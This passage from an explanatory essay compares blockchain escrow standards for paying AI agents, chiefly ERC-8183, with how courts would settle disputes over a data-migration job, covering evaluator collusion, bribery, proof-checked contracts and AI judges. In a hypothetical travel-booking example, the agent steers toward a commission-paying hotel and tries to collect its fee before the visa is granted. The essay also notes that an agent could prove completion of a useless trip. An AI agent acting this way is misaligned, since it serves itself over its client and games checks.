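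The decision is final only for the money in escrow. The losing side could still sue on the underlying agreement if it can identify the other side. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that these systems don't necessarily link an agent's identity to a verified person or company. A provider that knows its client only as a blockchain address has no practical way to take that client to court.

### The case for a minimal standard

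An early critic of finality in the public *ERC-8183* discussion thread asked what would happen to a provider that could have succeeded with a minor revision, and suggested letting a rejected job return to the funded state. Someone, apparently from the standard's team, replied that revision belongs before submission, because the provider can seek feedback while the job is funded and by submitting commits to "this is my best work". The critic answered that jobs need many different rules about commitment, and that a general standard shouldn't impose one of them.

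The team's answer works well when the provider can run the deciding test itself, as in the commission, where the provider could run the comparison script as often as it liked and submit only when nothing was missing. The answer works badly when the decision depends on the evaluator's judgement, because the evaluator has no duty to comment on drafts.

Crapis and colleagues argue that the small core is easier to build and to combine with other software. Developers can add bidding, identity checks or other rules through "hooks", extra programs that run before or after most steps. A hook can't block the refund after expiry. Another participant in the discussion has proposed hooks for deposits and reputation, along with a panel of reviewers, and has built a system that pays by milestone.

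ERC-8183's minimal core is not unreasonable in itself, since contract law also lets parties add to a short agreement. But when the parties add nothing, a common-law court would usually forgive a trivial defect and deduct something for it, whereas an ERC-8183 evaluator must either ignore the defect or deny the worker the whole price.

### When the evaluator isn't independent

A developer of a related insurance standard warned in the *ERC-8183* thread that the provider might secretly control the evaluator. The evaluator could then approve the job when the client has received nothing, the provider would collect the money, and the blockchain would show an ordinary completed job. The client can cheat too, because ERC-8183 lets it act as its own evaluator. It can reject good work, take the refund, and perhaps keep a copy of the files.

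Software can check that two roles have different addresses, but not that different people control them. Participants in the thread suggested three remedies:

- an independent arbitrator who can re-examine a decision
- a common way for outside services to report whether two addresses seem independent
- random selection from a pool of evaluators, each of whom has put down a deposit that it can lose for misconduct

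Selecting the evaluator at random stops the client from choosing itself, and a dishonest provider has to rely on chance to get its own evaluator. But *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) also lists direct bribery and pools full of fake evaluators among the risks, and a random draw does little to stop someone from bribing the evaluator it selects.

Sun and colleagues calculate how large a deposit would have to be to make bribery unprofitable:

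deposit > gain from cheating / (approvals needed × chance of losing the deposit)

Suppose the provider would gain $2,000 from a false approval, one evaluator decides, and a dishonest evaluator has a one-in-four chance of losing its deposit. To deter dishonesty, the deposit would have to exceed $8,000, four times the price of the job. For subjective work, the chance of a penalty may be close to zero because nobody can prove that the evaluator didn't honestly like the result, and then no deposit is large enough.

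The evaluator's fee can bias its verdict even without a bribe. In the reference code from Crapis and colleagues, the evaluator earns its fee only by approving the work, which gives it a reason to approve work it should reject. At least one test version, which its developers discuss in the thread, pays the evaluator for either verdict.

Crapis and colleagues recommend reputation systems or deposits for valuable jobs. ERC-8004 also includes a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found no working deployment of it on the main blockchains it studied. According to *Tempting the Agent*, another weakness of reputation is that a good name brings an agent larger jobs, which make that name more tempting to exploit.

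### Testing wrong approvals and silence

Sun and colleagues ran the unmodified ERC-8183 code on their own computers, using tasks that asked for a document's hash. When the decision was left to an appointed evaluator, the contract paid for all 12 wrong submissions and only 8 of 16 correct ones. The results show that the escrow itself has no protection against a bad decision. They don't estimate how often real evaluators fail, because the researchers staged the evaluator's mistakes and silences.

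The researchers then made payment depend on a program that recalculated the hash. The contract no longer paid for wrong work, but half the correct submissions still went unpaid because the program ran only when its operator chose to run it. The contract paid for all 16 correct submissions once the provider could start the check. A client and provider that agree on an automatic test should therefore also agree that either can run it.

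Deadlines caused another problem. In eight of 12 staged late cases, the evaluator could still approve the work after the job had expired, because nobody had yet claimed the refund. The result then depends on whether the evaluator approves the work before someone claims the refund.

BNB Chain's *BNBAgent SDK*, a software kit for a different blockchain, reverses the rule on silence. The client has a fixed period to dispute the work, and if it doesn't, anyone can trigger payment to the provider. If the client does object, a group of pre-approved voters can reject the work and return the money. If too few of them vote before the job expires, the client can still reclaim the price. This protects the provider from an absent client, but a client that raises a baseless dispute may win because too few voters take part.

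### How much people use it

Crapis and colleagues submitted ERC-8183 in February 2026, and it was still a draft on 24 November. *The Commerce Layer*, a blog post by the vendor Ethernal, reports more than $3 million in transactions among over 3,400 agents on the standard's predecessor, a system that the company Virtuals Protocol ran before ERC-8183 existed.

EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* reports that World Chain adopted the standard in March, with an option to require a verified human as the evaluator. BNB Chain says its kit is live on its main network and calls it the first live implementation. Neither announcement shows how many jobs have been completed. A developer in the *ERC-8183* thread has run another version with real money since April, but advises users to keep less than $100 in each wallet until it has had an outside audit.

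The same thread contains an unusually detailed account of five test jobs, each worth five units of play money. The first two expired because the script that created them allowed only two hours, too little for an evaluator working by hand. In the third, the evaluator couldn't retrieve the work and rejected it, so the participants ran it again as the fifth job. The fourth and fifth succeeded. None of the three failures was related to the quality of the work. A court would probably have expected the provider in the third job to send the file again.

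Two companies took turns as provider and evaluator in these tests. That is harmless with play money, but in a real market each would have a reason to approve the other's work.

### Payment on proof

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that needs no evaluator wherever a machine can check the requirement. The client and provider write their agreement in a formal language. The agent then works inside an "Airlock", a closed environment whose software both sides have inspected, and must supply a mathematical proof that each action can't break the agreement. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

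In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may spend at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agency's €300 fee is held in escrow. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, and a second request returns the same recorded score. It later tries to collect the fee before the consulate has granted the visa, and the Airlock blocks that too.

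Once the agent proves that it has all three bookings and the visa, the Airlock releases the fee without the family's approval, so the family can't withhold payment for finished work. The agency can't get paid by submitting a confident completion report without that proof. Both can read a log of every accepted action and its proof, which they could use to settle many of the factual questions in a dispute.

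Payment in the example is still all or nothing. If the consulate refuses the visa, the family gets the €300 back even if the agency booked excellent hotels. The parties could presumably write graduated payments into the contract, but they would have to define each step formally before work began.

A proof establishes only what the contract requires. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. The agent could book a useless trip, prove completion, and collect its fee. The proof also depends on outside services behaving as the contract assumes, so it can fail if a hotel confirms a booking and then gives away the room. The theory comes with computer-checked proofs, but Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured whether agents can find the proofs they need in time and finish useful jobs at a reasonable cost.

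This method would suit the migration well, because it is easy to state formally that every customer number in the old database appears in the new one, with matching fields. The agent could not have proved this with 9,700 records, so it would have found the gap while it could still fix it. "Clear documentation" would be much harder to formalise. For terms like this, the parties can appoint an "expert", such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as the truth.

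The two approaches may also merge. Contributors to the *ERC-8183* thread are working on another draft, ERC-8274, that would let a proof-checking program serve as the evaluator.

### AI judges

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect complex jobs to need AI judges, since an ordinary smart contract can't assess the quality of a report or a design. The judge would read the work and the contract's terms, then return a pass or a fail for the smart contract to act on. They say these judges must resist manipulation, come from independent bodies and undergo strict performance tests.

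Companies are already trying this. In the *ERC-8183* discussion, one described a test in which three models reviewed a piece of work. Two approved it and the third rejected it for insufficient evidence. The agreement score was 0.667, just under the company's threshold of 0.7, so the evaluator rejected the job. In a paid job, the provider would have lost the entire payment even though two of the three models approved the work. The company sets higher thresholds for riskier work, but admits they are "not empirically calibrated".

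Sun and colleagues tested 14 models as judges. Each model judged 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness. People had rated 72 of the answers below the researchers' pass mark and 48 at or above it.

| Judge | Poor answers approved (of 72) | Good answers not approved (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

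Among these four, the judges that approved fewer poor answers also rejected more good ones. Most of the 14 were small models, and stronger ones may do better. Another model, GLM-5.3, gave no usable decision on 39 of the 120 answers, nearly always because it ran out of tokens. When the researchers passed the decisions through an ERC-8183 escrow, every missing decision led to a refund for the client, so a provider could lose its fee because the judge ran out of tokens.

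Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers paired Qwen3.5 9B with a Gemma model and required both to approve. Gemma gave a usable verdict on 17 of the 19 poor answers that Qwen had approved, and approved them all. With a third judge, wrong approvals fell to 13 if all three had to approve, but rose to 34 if a majority was enough.

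A standard formula shows how shared errors weaken a panel. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel averages out errors only as well as this number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, seven judges are worth 7 / 4 = 1.75 independent ones.

AI judges seem most suitable for frequent jobs where paying a person to judge would cost more than the work, but the losing side should still be able to pay for a human review. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Service Plan Would Pair Escrow Payments With Human Review* (2026) reports a November proposal to send disputes about quality to people, starting with a limited trial. One platform in the *ERC-8183* discussion instead uses a panel of AI agents whose verdict no human can override, which would be a poor way to decide a $2,000 dispute about documentation.

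### The migration in escrow and in court

Suppose the client had put the $2,000 into an ERC-8183 escrow under the original order. The table compares what the provider would receive with what a court would probably award, before fees and legal costs. In the first case, the client loses only the $150 it costs to recover the missing records. In the second, the client also loses $2,700 in profit.

| Who decides | Records cost $150 to recover | Client also loses $2,700 in profit |
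|---|---|---|
| Court | $1,850 | Nothing, and the provider pays the client $850 |
| Escrow, evaluator approves | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Escrow, evaluator rejects or stays silent | Nothing | Nothing |
| BNB Chain's version, client stays silent | $2,000 | $2,000 |

In the first case, an honest evaluator who reads the order literally would reject the work, leaving the provider $1,850 worse off than in court. Approving it would leave the client only $150 worse off. The evaluator therefore gets closer to the legal result by approving work that fails the order. In the second case, rejection is better, but the client still gets $850 less than in court because an escrow can refund only what it holds.

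The escrow pays within minutes of a decision, which is its one clear advantage. A court may take months, and neither side would sensibly hire a lawyer over a $150 dispute. The parties could instead use an arbitrator, a private judge who can award part of the price and whose decision courts normally enforce, but the arbitrator's fee might also exceed the amount at stake.

Splitting the job could bring the escrow closer to partial payment. Suppose the parties set aside $1,600 for the records and created ten escrow jobs of 1,000 records each, at $160 a job. If all 300 missing records were in one job, the provider would lose $160, close to the court's deduction. But if they were spread over all ten, the provider would lose all $1,600.

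For a $2,000 job, an ordinary escrow company and a named expert would do better. The parties could add three clauses to the improved order:

> 20. On delivery, both parties will record a hash of every file. Until six months after acceptance, the provider will keep the agent's full log and the client will keep its test results. If a party can't produce a record it had to keep, the engineer in clause 7 may assume the record would have helped the other side.
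> 21. An escrow company will hold the $2,000 and pay it out when the parties agree or the engineer decides. She may divide it under clauses 15, 17 and 18. If she does not decide within ten working days, the parties will appoint a replacement, and the money will stay in escrow.
> 22. The engineer must disclose any connection with either party, and her fee will not depend on her decision. The decision binds both parties unless she hid a connection or made a gross mistake. Claims for lost profit under clause 19 go to court, or to an arbitrator if both parties agree.

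If the provider claimed that the client had deleted the records, the engineer would check the hash of the delivered database and count 9,700 customers. If the client chose to keep the database and the script, the escrow company would pay the provider the $1,410 due under clauses 17 and 18 and return $590 to the client.
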